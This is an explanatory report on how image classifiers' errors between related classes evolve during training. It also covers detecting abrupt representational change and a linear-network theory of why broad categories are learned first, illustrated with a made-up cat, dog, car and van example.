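# Early class confusion and sudden changes of representation in neural network training

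## Training, checkpoints and the errors a classifier makes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually corrects the weights using labelled examples. Early in training, a network often separates broad groups, such as animals and artefacts, while still confusing the classes within them. Its internal activity also changes unevenly, and can shift far more in one short period of training than in the periods just before and after it. Most of the evidence about errors comes from image classifiers, while much of the evidence about sudden internal change comes from language models and small artificial tasks.

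An invented classifier with four labels (cat, dog, car and van) can serve as an example. Cat and dog belong to one superclass (a group of related classes), animals, and car and van belong to another, vehicles. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a similar split. Its thousand classes sit at the bottom of a hierarchy with seven groups at the top, and Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* that two of these groups, artefacts and animals, contain 95% of the images.

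### From gradient descent to linear probes

For each picture the network returns four probabilities that add up to one. The loss measures how bad they are. For a picture of a cat, the usual choice (cross-entropy) is $-\ln p(\text{cat})$, which is about 1.39 when the network gives cat a probability of 0.25 and about 0.11 when it gives 0.9. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

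$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of pictures. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so 40,000 pictures in batches of 100 make an epoch of 400 steps. Every so often the training program saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint. Work on how networks develop consists largely of comparing checkpoints, and a change that came and went between two of them leaves no trace.

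The network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. A representation is the pattern of activations that a layer produces for an input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the representation of a set of inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. If a layer has 512 units and the test set has 400 pictures, the matrix is 400 by 512. Running the same pictures through every checkpoint gives a series of matrices, and the distance between two of them measures how much the representation changed.

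A feature is a direction or unit in a representation that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as whiskers or a sliding door. Directions (weighted combinations of units) matter because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, adds a stricter requirement that turning a feature up or down should also change what the model does. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, find candidate features from activations alone, so this report uses "feature" in the looser sense unless a study ran the stricter test.

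*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe, which can test whether a layer holds enough information to tell cats from dogs. The probe is a separate linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$, trained to predict the label from one layer's activations $h$ while the network is frozen. (Softmax turns scores into probabilities.) *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) follows a network through training by fitting a new probe for each layer at each chosen epoch, separately from the network's own training. A probe on an early checkpoint of the four-class network might well separate cats from dogs better than the network's own output does. The layer would then already hold the information, but the output layer would not yet be using it well.

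Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can read a property from the activations even if later layers don't use it. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with the property, such as the grass behind the dogs. One check on the probe's own capacity is to retrain it on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

### Two confusion matrices

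A confusion matrix gives, for each true class, the share of its examples that the network assigns to each class. With 100 test pictures per class, counts and percentages coincide. Suppose the four-class network produces this matrix at the end of epoch 2:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Dog | 38 | 52 | 6 | 4 |
| Car | 5 | 5 | 54 | 36 |
| Van | 4 | 6 | 42 | 48 |

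and this one at the end of epoch 50:

| True class | Cat | Dog | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 8 | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 92 | 7 |
| Van | 1 | 0 | 10 | 89 |

Accuracy is the sum of the confusion matrix's diagonal entries divided by the sum of all its entries. It rises from 51% (204 of 400) at epoch 2 to 90.5% (362 of 400) at epoch 50. Superclass accuracy also counts a cat labelled "dog" as correct, since both are animals, and it rises from 90% (360 of 400) to 99% (396 of 400). The network therefore already distinguishes animals from vehicles well at epoch 2. When it gets the superclass right at that epoch, it picks the right class 57% of the time (204 of 360), compared with 50% for guessing at random between the two classes.

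Related-class confusion means errors between classes of the same superclass. The early network makes 196 errors, of which 156 (80%) are within a superclass. The late network makes 38, of which 34 (89%) are within a superclass. The share rose because errors between animals and vehicles fell from 40 to 4, a faster drop than the fall of more than three quarters in errors within a superclass. Reporting only the share could give the false impression that cats and dogs became harder to tell apart.

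The share also needs a baseline. A network that guesses at random among the four labels makes a third of its errors within the superclass, since one of the three wrong labels belongs to it. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with six animal classes and four vehicle classes, random guessing puts about 47% of errors within the superclass. A share of 60% would therefore be striking in the four-class example but much less so in CIFAR-10.

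### Jumps in accuracy, in representation and across layers

Some papers on sudden change measure jumps in accuracy or loss from one checkpoint to the next, some measure jumps in a layer's representation, and others measure sharp differences between neighbouring layers within a single checkpoint. It is easy to apply a result about one of these to another by mistake.

Swapping the output-layer weights for "cat" and "dog" in the network at epoch 50 makes it label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Accuracy drops from 90.5% to 49.5%, although nothing before the output layer has changed. Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that when two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. Accuracy can also jump without such a swap. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on forty cat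 pictures that the network had been calling dogs, accuracy gains ten points even though little inside the network has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes delayed generalisation as a late readout of slow internal change.

It is also easy to change a network's activations without changing its outputs. Many networks use units that pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the incoming weights and the offset of such a unit by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, makes its activations ten times larger but leaves every output of the network unchanged. Whether this counts as a change of representation depends on how the distance between representations is measured, and some measures are designed to ignore broad classes of such changes.

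Representations also change in real training runs while the loss stays flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) follows small transformers (the type of network behind language models) through a long loss plateau. Early in the plateau, the representations of different input symbols become nearly parallel, with cosine similarities often above 0.9, and they spread out again as performance improves. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), a small network learns to imitate another. Its loss bounces between two levels for thousands of steps, while the input directions it depends on stay aligned with the other network's or become more aligned. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports something similar for arithmetic and explains that once the network gets every training example right, the loss measures only its confidence. The last two results concern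 continuing change, which need not be sudden.

Another reason a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of smooth learning is that the loss is an average. If one skill arrives suddenly at step 3,000, another at step 3,400 and hundreds more at other times, the average can still fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights, then groups examples whose curves bend at the same time. On three-digit addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions of the digits, and grouping them by the split curves also recovered the skill of carrying. This method detects jumps in the loss and does not directly measure changes in activations.

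Representations can also differ sharply between layers of a network that has finished training. Doimo and colleagues took a trained 152-layer network and 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes, and measured at each layer what fraction of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours shared its class. After layer 142, the fraction rose from 0.10 to 0.72 within the last few layers. They liken this to a phase transition, but the change is across depth, with the weights fixed, and would look the same whether training had produced it gradually or in one leap. Conversely, a network with a single hidden layer can show a jump in accuracy during training, though it has no series of hidden layers in which to observe such a rise.

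Jumps of different kinds can be related. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained the language model BERT from three random starts. The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and at the onset of this drop some of the model's attention heads (the parts that link one word to another) abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words. Scores on a grammar test rose sharply only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities failed to appear. This intervention links the two jumps, which their order alone could only have suggested.

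### What counts as abrupt, and what counts as predicting

An abrupt change is a change much larger than those over neighbouring training intervals of equal length. The condition of equal length matters because many projects save checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on. A representation that drifts at a perfectly constant speed will then seem to move twice as far each time. Chen and colleagues locate a break in a measured quantity $f$ by comparing the intervals on either side of each moment $t$:

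$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

If accuracy at epochs 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 is 62, 63, 64, 78 and 79%, the gains are 1, 1, 14 and 1 points, and the formula picks epoch 14. It would also pick an epoch on a curve with no real break, because there is always a largest gain. The formula can therefore date a break, but confirming that there was one requires comparing the largest gain with those around it.

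A fixed threshold can also be too low. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) counted a "phase transition" whenever class separability (the share of a representation's total variance that lies between class averages) moved by more than 5% of its starting value between measurements, in any of four blocks of layers. With measurements every five epochs over 50 epochs, there were about ten intervals, and the largest network averaged 8.7 transitions on CIFAR-10. Because nearly every interval qualified, the count probably reflects how much the network changed overall.

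"Phase transition" has no single agreed meaning in this literature. Chen and colleagues use it interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence", and Kangaslahti and colleagues call it colloquial. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), the transition happens as one varies the learning rate, not over training time. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) distinguishes dynamical transitions, which a network makes during training, from Bayesian ones, which are changes in the weights that Bayesian statistics would favour. It includes a Bayesian transition that never appeared in training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a warning that the term is a metaphor, because training happens far from the equilibrium that thermodynamics assumes.

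Barez and colleagues deliberately use "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative changes in behaviour or internals that may be neither simultaneous nor discontinuous. They do so because behaviour and internals often change at different times. In grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, the mechanism for the general solution develops gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps late. This is a fair reason for a survey to define the term broadly, but it also means that a "phase transition" in one paper may not be an abrupt change.

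An early measurement predicts a later outcome, as the term is used here, only if it improves the forecast beyond what the data alone would allow. Cats look more like dogs than like vans, so anyone who has seen the pictures can guess that a network will confuse cats with dogs early and will later need features that separate them. But if one of two runs on the same pictures confuses cats and dogs more than the other at epoch 2, the pictures cannot explain the difference. If runs that differ in this way reliably end up with different features, the early errors provide information about those features that the pictures do not.

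In Jithendrakumar's experiments, the number of transitions correlated at −0.84 with final test accuracy across 30 runs on CIFAR-10, but the count mostly reflected which of three sizes of network was used. The smallest network averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, and the largest averaged 8.7 and 74.0%. With network type controlled for as a category, the correlation was +0.04, and it was not significant on any of the four datasets. Controlling for depth as a linear effect instead left a significant correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. However, the relationship there was not linear, as networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers averaged 0.8, 7.8 and 7.8 transitions. With 15 runs on that dataset, a modest real effect could still have gone undetected. The full count is also available only after training ends, so it can't be used to forecast final accuracy.

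*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a progress measure as any function of the state of training that predicts the time to convergence. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to checkpoints saved earlier in training, so nearly all the evidence that these measures can give early warning is retrospective.

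Do a classifier's early errors predict, in this sense, which lasting features form later? How can researchers detect an abrupt change in a representation, and what causes such a change?

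## How confusion between related classes changes during training

When similar classes are placed next to each other in an ImageNet confusion matrix, the errors gather in square blocks along the diagonal. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues found that two large blocks, natural objects and artefacts, contained more than 98% of the errors made by publicly available trained networks. They then trained AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and plotted its confusion matrix during training. The two blocks were already visible after the first epoch. Subgroups emerged inside them during the second, and by the last epoch most of the remaining errors fell within narrow groups of classes.

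*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) replaces each cell of the confusion matrix with a small plot of its value over training, which works for up to about 20 classes. One test case was a small network trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Two of these superclasses contain vehicles, and confusion between them grew as the network overfitted (kept improving on its training pictures but not on new ones). So errors between similar classes do not always shrink with more training. The network also mistook streetcars for buses, which are in the other vehicle superclass, more often than for anything in the streetcar's own superclass.

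Both teams were building tools for inspecting classifiers, and neither compared its superclasses with arbitrary groups of classes. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the early success on broad groups is due to such groups being easy to guess.

### Three superclasses in six epochs

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) sorted ImageNet's thousand classes using WordNet, a database that links nouns to their hypernyms, or broader terms ("dog" is a hypernym of "bulldog"). This gave 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else, including plants, fungi and people. They trained their networks on the thousand classes, without labels for the broader groups.

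Superclass accuracy has a large head start. A network that picked among the thousand classes at random would name the right class 0.1% of the time, but it would land in the right superclass with probability

$$0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.080^2 \approx 0.437,$$

or about 44%. Malashin and colleagues measure progress by relative accuracy, which is accuracy at epoch $t$ divided by the best accuracy of the whole run:

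$$A_R(t) = \frac{A(t)}{A(T)},$$

where $T$ is the epoch with the highest accuracy. This puts every way of grouping the classes on a scale that ends at 1, but it does not remove the head start. A network guessing at random would begin near 0 for classes and at about 0.45 for the three superclasses.

The control therefore uses three random groups of 522, 398 and 80 classes. These match the real superclasses only in size, so they are equally easy to guess. If the network names the right class with probability $a$, and its errors fall into the random groups by chance, its accuracy on those groups should be $a + (1-a)\times 0.437$. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier whose final class accuracy was 79%, the predicted accuracy is 88.2% and the measured accuracy was 87.6%.

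ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the semantic superclasses in 6 epochs, out of 200. On the random groups it took 64. Relative accuracy could still flatter one side of this comparison, because the two groupings end at different heights (97.7% and 87.6%). Malashin and colleagues also define a corrected gain, which subtracts the chance level $B$ from top and bottom:

$$G_R(t) = \frac{A(t) - B}{A(T) - B}.$$

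At the two 95% marks, the corrected gain is 91% for the superclasses and 90% for the random groups. The marks are therefore about equally hard to reach, and guessing does not explain the gap. The formula for random groups also implies that their corrected gain equals class accuracy divided by final class accuracy. ResNet-50 therefore took roughly 64 epochs to reach 90% of its final accuracy on the thousand classes.

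Malashin and colleagues repeated the count for other divisions of the hierarchy, including some that use only the animal pictures. Across all the pictures, random groups took nearly 11 times as long as semantic ones when there were three groups. With 72 groups they took less than 4 times as long, although the gap in epochs was wider (83 against 58):

| Pictures | Number of groups | Epochs to 95%, semantic groups | Epochs to 95%, random groups |
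|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| All | 7 | 25 | 109 |
| All | 72 | 31 | 114 |
| Animals | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Animals | 3 | 12 | 96 |
| Animals | 7 | 20 | 109 |
| Animals | 18 | 48 | 114 |

The 72 groups come from one level of WordNet without manual merging, so the result does not depend on how the researchers combined smaller categories. Relative accuracy on superclasses also rose faster in a smaller ResNet, in MobileNet-V3 (a compact network for phones) and in ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). The exact epoch counts probably depend on the training recipe, because the learning rate fell gradually over all 200 epochs and class accuracy tends to keep rising slowly under such a schedule.

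### Where the remaining errors fall

Out of every 100 pictures, the trained ResNet-50 gets the class wrong for 21 and the superclass wrong for 2.3. In the other 18.7 errors, it picks the wrong class within the correct superclass. These make up 89% of all errors, compared with about 44% if errors were random. The share is 88 or 89% for the other three networks, although their class accuracies range from 69.8 to 75.6%.

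The same data imply that at epoch 6, roughly three quarters or more of the network's errors already stayed inside the correct superclass. Superclass accuracy was about 93%, so the network put about 7 pictures in 100 in the wrong superclass. Class accuracy must still have been below about 70%, since the random groups did not reach their own mark until epoch 64. This means at least 30 pictures in 100 got the wrong class.

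Malashin and colleagues also tracked how far each error rate was above its final value, as a proportion of that value. This proportion was much larger for superclasses during the first 10 to 20 epochs. After that, the error rates for classes, superclasses and random groups fell at about the same proportional rate, so the share of errors within a superclass must have stayed close to 89% for most of the run. Early training removes most of the other errors, and confusion between related classes then makes up most of the remaining errors until the end of training, while the total keeps falling.

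### Distances between classes inside the network

Errors show only which class the network ranked highest. To see whether the hierarchy is also present in the activations, Malashin and colleagues measured how close the pictures of one class are to the pictures of another. Plain distances had not shown the classes separating during training, so they first compressed the activations to ten numbers per picture with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. For each pair of classes, they then computed how often a picture of the first had a picture of the second within a given radius, and averaged this over radii. They measured the distance between two classes in WordNet as the number of links on the shortest path between them.

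The correlation between the two sets of distances rose steeply over the first five epochs. It peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers around the middle of training and then declined. The correlation was weaker in the lower layers throughout.

*Hypernym Bias* describes the learned representations as closely aligned with the semantic structure of the data. That is a strong description for a correlation of 0.6, since a linear fit at that level accounts for only 36% of the variation in distances. Some of the mismatch may come from WordNet, whose links are a crude measure of how alike two things look. The paper's confusion matrices for epochs 1, 5 and 200 had clear blocks early on, but with breaks inside them where the network's errors did not match WordNet.

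The late decline fits neural collapse, the state late in training in which class averages become equally far apart. The hierarchy can fade from the activations while 89% of errors still follow it, because the distances were measured on training pictures and the errors on pictures the network had not trained on. A network can spread out the classes on training pictures and still confuse related classes on new ones.

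### Weaker effects on CIFAR-100 and DBPedia

On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 20 official superclasses again rose faster than on random groups of the same size, but the difference was smaller and was clearest on the training images. Malashin and colleagues attribute this to the superclasses having only five classes each and to loose definitions such as "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2". The misplaced streetcar class in ConfusionFlow supports the second explanation.

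The other check used text from DBPedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, which the researchers merged into five superclasses. They then trained BERT, which had already trained on general text, to classify the entries. A gap between the error rates for superclasses and random groups appeared within the first few hundred steps. Final error rates were 0.67% for classes, 0.48% for random groups and 0.37% for superclasses, so about 45% of the final errors stayed inside a superclass and about 28% stayed inside a random group. The model therefore confused related classes more often than random grouping would predict, but more than half of its errors crossed a superclass boundary, unlike on ImageNet. The superclasses are also odd, with one grouping athletes and politicians with plants and another grouping buildings with means of transport. Since BERT had already learned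 a great deal about words before this task, the experiment provides little evidence about which distinctions a network learns first when trained from scratch.

### Two explanations that failed their tests

The early layers of image classifiers tend to settle before the later ones. If early layers were enough to tell animals from artefacts, this order alone could explain why networks learn to separate broad groups before finer classes. Alsallakh and colleagues reported that the early layers of AlexNet separate broad groups nearly as well as the output does.

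Malashin and colleagues tested the idea with linear probes on several checkpoints of ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer. In every case, the probe on the top layer recognised superclasses better than any probe on an intermediate layer. In ResNet-18, the four successive blocks of layers gave superclass accuracies of 73.2, 79.6, 87.7 and 95.5%. Chance is 44%, so the first block holds a good deal of information about superclasses, but its probe makes six times as many superclass errors as the probe on the last block. These probes were trained on only ten pictures per class, and on early layers they did worse than probes trained on the full data, but Malashin and colleagues report that the comparison between layers came out the same with the stronger probes. Alsallakh and colleagues used a different network, and "nearly as well" is a looser standard than these figures, so Malashin's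 later result is the better guide. It rules out early layers as a sufficient basis for recognising superclasses, although the early layers' quick settling could still help the later layers.

Image detail was another possible explanation for the early confusion between related classes. Networks often learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before fine ones, and a blurred photograph is usually enough to tell a dog from a lorry but not a terrier from a spaniel. If this explanation were right, a network should rely more on coarse detail early in training and be less affected by blur. Malashin and colleagues blurred pictures by various amounts and ran them through ResNet-50 at epochs 10 and 195 and the vision transformer at epochs 5 and 140. Neither network relied more on coarse detail at the early checkpoint, whether it was scored on classes or superclasses. This counts against the image-detail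 explanation, but blurring pictures does not test theories about the smoothness of the function that the network computes.

### Turning errors into a graph

A hidden layer outputs activations rather than labels, so a confusion matrix can't be computed from it directly. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) obtain one by training a linear probe to predict labels from the layer's activations. Their method, GRAPHIC, can train the probe on the true labels, which is the usual choice, or on the network's own predictions. A probe trained on the predictions learns to reproduce the network's mistakes as far as the layer's activations allow. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the training images, then built one confusion matrix from the remaining 20% and another from validation images.

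They then delete the diagonal and read the matrix as a graph. Each class is a point, and an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ has a weight $C_{ij}$ equal to the share of class $i$'s pictures labelled $j$. Modularity measures how far the arrows stay inside groups, compared with what the totals for each class would lead one to expect:

$$Q = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(C_{ij} - \frac{\text{out}_i\,\text{in}_j}{t}\right).$$

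Here $t$ is the total weight of all arrows, $\text{out}_i$ is the weight leaving class $i$ and $\text{in}_j$ is the weight arriving at class $j$. In the invented cat, dog, car and van network, 80% of the errors at epoch 2 stay inside a superclass. Animals and vehicles each send and receive half of all errors, so the expected share is 50% and $Q$ is 0.30. At epoch 50, 89% of the errors stay inside a superclass and $Q$ is 0.39. GRAPHIC discovers groups with an algorithm that searches for the division of the classes with the largest $Q$, using no information about what the classes mean.

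Assortativity scores a grouping that a person has chosen in advance. It averages the arrows between each pair of groups, so that large groups do not dominate, and rescales the result:

$$r = \frac{\text{share inside groups} - \text{expected share}}{1 - \text{expected share}}.$$

A score of 1 means that every error stays inside its group, and a score near 0 means that the grouping is unrelated to the errors. The four-class network scores 0.59 at epoch 2 and 0.79 at epoch 50. In the journal version, Fröhlich and colleagues give a different formula for the expected share, the sum of the squared entries of the table of averages. With that formula, errors spread evenly over two equal groups would score 0.33, but the paper reports scores close to 0 for random groups, which fits the formula given in this report.

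### Epochs 1, 26 and 71

Fröhlich and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and drew the graph of its last block of layers at three points in training. After one epoch, the network classified 3.14% of images correctly, and most of its errors assigned images to a few classes, especially computer keyboard, sea and possum. Early in training, a small vision transformer's errors also concentrated on a few classes, though different ones.

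To find out where the hubs come from, the researchers trained ResNet-50 again from the same starting weights but changed the order of the training pictures. Road replaced sea as a hub and bear replaced possum, while keyboard remained a hub. Data order therefore affects which classes become hubs, but it isn't the only factor. Something in the starting weights or in the keyboard pictures may favour that class. Because the experiment compared only two orders, it can't show how often a given class would become a hub. In the finished network, the early hubs belonged to different groups, so they did not develop into a single group.

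When Fröhlich and colleagues trained probes on the true labels, the hubs did not appear, and early in training these probes were more accurate than the network itself. Much of the early over-prediction therefore seems to come from how the output layer maps activations to classes.

At epoch 26, when accuracy was 54.95%, the discovered groups made sense to a human reader, with clusters of people, trees, animals and everyday objects, but there were still many errors between groups. At epoch 71, accuracy was 70.26%, and the network had more groups with fewer errors between them. Modularity and accuracy both rose in steps because of a rule that cut the learning rate whenever the loss stopped improving. Retraining the probes from five random starts barely changed modularity, but this doesn't show how much the groups would vary if the network itself were retrained.

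Some human categories fitted the errors much better than others. When Fröhlich and colleagues divided the 100 classes into natural and man-made things, assortativity was already fairly high after one epoch and then rose further. Assortativity for CIFAR-100's official superclasses also rose, and was higher in deeper layers, but it stayed low throughout. The official scheme spreads mammals over several superclasses by size and habitat, so a fox mistaken for a wolf counts as an error between superclasses. A division into six intuitive groups, such as land animals, people and plants, scored nearly as high as the two-way split, so the number of groups accounts for only a little of the difference.

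Some of the errors left at epoch 71 come from the pictures and their labels, and more training will not remove them. Most maples in CIFAR-100 appear in autumn colours and most oaks in green. When the researchers recoloured five pictures of oaks, the network changed its answer to maple for two of them and gave maple a higher probability for the other three. The network also confused boys, girls and babies, as did 31 volunteers who labelled the same pictures, though less often. When the volunteers saw a picture a second time, they gave it a different label in 17% of cases.

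Errors between distant classes are not always arbitrary either. In an earlier block of the fully trained network, the probe often classified flatfish as men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding the fish, which may explain the error.

### Two kinds of early error

"Early confusion" thus covers two kinds of error. In one, the network assigns too many examples to a few classes, which vary partly by chance between training runs. In the other, it mistakes related classes for one another because it has learned what they have in common but not yet what distinguishes them.

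Errors caused by a hub class can look like confusion between related classes. Suppose the four-class network labelled every picture "van". Its confusion matrix would show all 100 cars labelled as vans, which looks like severe related-class confusion, but all the cats and dogs would be labelled as vans too. Of the 300 errors, 100 would fall inside a superclass, the same third that random guessing gives. Adding up each column of the matrix shows the hub, and comparing the share of errors inside superclasses with chance shows whether the network confuses related classes more than random guessing would.

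Hubs dominate at the start of training, when accuracy is a few per cent. Confusion between related classes takes over once the network can tell broad groups apart, and on ImageNet it then accounts for most errors until the end of training. Nobody has established exactly when the change happens, and counting in epochs obscures the timing because the number of steps in an epoch varies between experiments. In GRAPHIC's experiment, with 50,000 training images in batches of 1,024, the first epoch was about 49 steps. An epoch of ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, takes about 4,700 steps at a batch size of 256. This difference may be why Alsallakh and colleagues saw neat blocks after one epoch and Fröhlich and colleagues saw hubs.

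The two kinds of confusion can also overlap. GRAPHIC's first-epoch graph already showed the split between natural and man-made classes, alongside the hubs. The network may have been labelling many animals "possum" and many objects "keyboard", so that its errors followed the split even though the particular class was arbitrary. A fox labelled "possum" at that stage is an error between related classes, but the label might have been "bear" if the training pictures had been shuffled differently.

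## Why broad categories are learned before finer ones

Neither early layers nor coarse image detail explained why ResNet-50 learned ImageNet's broad groups much sooner than its thousand classes. The fullest explanation comes from a linear network with one hidden layer, which is far too simple to classify photographs. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how such a network learns the properties of things. It first learns the distinctions that account for most of the data, and in hierarchical data those are usually the broad ones.

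### Splitting the data into modes

The network receives the name of an item and has to output the item's properties. Its input is one-hot, meaning a list of zeros with a single one that marks the item, so "cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose it has to learn the following table, in which 0 means that a property does not apply:

| Property | Cat | Dog | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathes | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
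| Has fur | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Has legs | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Purrs | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a cargo bay | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A linear network only multiplies and adds. With weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, its output for input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the function develops differently during training when there are two.

The input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma$ drives the learning. To compute it, multiply each property value by each input value and add up the products over all the training items. With one-hot inputs, the result is simply the table above. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, then splits it into modes:

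$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each mode links a pattern over items, $v_k$, to a pattern over properties, $u_k$. Both patterns have length 1, and the strength $s_k$ measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The patterns of different modes are at right angles, so the modes don't overlap.

This table has three modes. The broad mode separates animals from vehicles. Its item pattern is $(1, 1, -1, -1)/2$, and it gives each of the first three properties a weight of $1/\sqrt3$. Its strength is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, and multiplying this by an animal's value in the item pattern and a property's weight ($3.46 \times \tfrac12 \times 1/\sqrt3$) gives the 1 in the table. The two fine modes separate cat from dog and car from van, each through a single property, and each has a strength of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. In a table this simple, a mode's strength is the square root of the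 number of entries it accounts for, which is 12 for the broad mode and 2 for each fine one. The broad mode is stronger because it covers more items and more properties.

A broader distinction is not always stronger than a finer one. If seven properties separated cat from dog, that mode would have a strength of $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$ and the network would learn it first. Saxe and colleagues prove that strength falls with each finer level of a hierarchy when properties pass down a family tree with a small chance of changing at every branch. They also construct hierarchies whose middle or bottom level is strongest by making the groups at that level opposites of one another.

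### A plateau, then a fast rise

With a small learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error changes the two matrices as follows:

$$T\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad T\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^{\top}.$$

The bracket is the part of the table that the network has yet to learn, and the time constant $T$, in epochs, is one divided by the learning rate. If one rewrites the weights in terms of the modes, the equations separate into an independent pair for each mode. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry a mode. Then

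$$T\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad T\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd).$$

When the starting weights are small, $c$ and $d$ stay roughly equal. Their product $a = cd$ is the strength with which the whole network has learned the mode, and it obeys $T\,da/dt = 2a(s-a)$. The solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. Solving for time instead gives

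$$t = \frac{T}{2s}\,\ln\frac{a\,(s-a_0)}{a_0\,(s-a)}.$$

Take $a_0 = 0.001$ and ask when a mode reaches half its final strength. For the broad mode the answer is $T/6.93 \times \ln 3463 \approx 1.18T$, and for the fine modes it is $T/2.83 \times \ln 1413 \approx 2.56T$. With a learning rate of 0.01, these are epochs 118 and 256. The full curves run like this:

| Time | Broad mode, share learned | Fine modes, share learned |
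|---|---|---|
| 0.5T | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1.0T | 23% | 1% |
| 1.5T | 90% | 5% |
| 1.8T | 99% | 10% |
| 2.5T | 100% | 45% |
| 3.5T | 100% | 93% |

The plateau comes from the factor $a$ in $2a(s-a)$. Each layer changes in proportion to the strength of the other, so when both are close to zero, neither changes much. Growth speeds up as the layers strengthen. The broad mode takes 0.86T to reach 10% but only another 0.63T to reach 90%, after which the factor $(s-a)$ slows its growth to a stop. Reducing the starting value from a thousandth to a millionth delays the halfway point by about 1.0T for the broad mode and 2.4T for the fine ones, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes exactly as long as before. Smaller starting weights make the rise look more abrupt only because the wait before it is longer.

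A network with a single weight matrix has no such factor. Its modes obey $T\,db/dt = s - b$, so they move fastest at the start, and modes that start at zero all reach half their final value at 0.69T, whatever their strength. In this theory, the second layer produces both the plateaus and the order of learning.

At 1.8T, the output for "cat" is 0.99 on each of the three animal properties, 0.10 on purring and 0 on the cargo bay. The output for "dog" is the same except for −0.10 on purring. Each output is still closest to the correct description, so the network would make no mistakes without noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every output mimics the variation among photographs of cats. The network would then mistake about 42% of cats for dogs and about 0.1% for vehicles. Once all the modes are complete, it would still mistake 2.3% of cats for dogs and almost none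 for vehicles. Most errors after the broad mode is learned are therefore confusions between related classes, and this remains true at the end of training, as on ImageNet.

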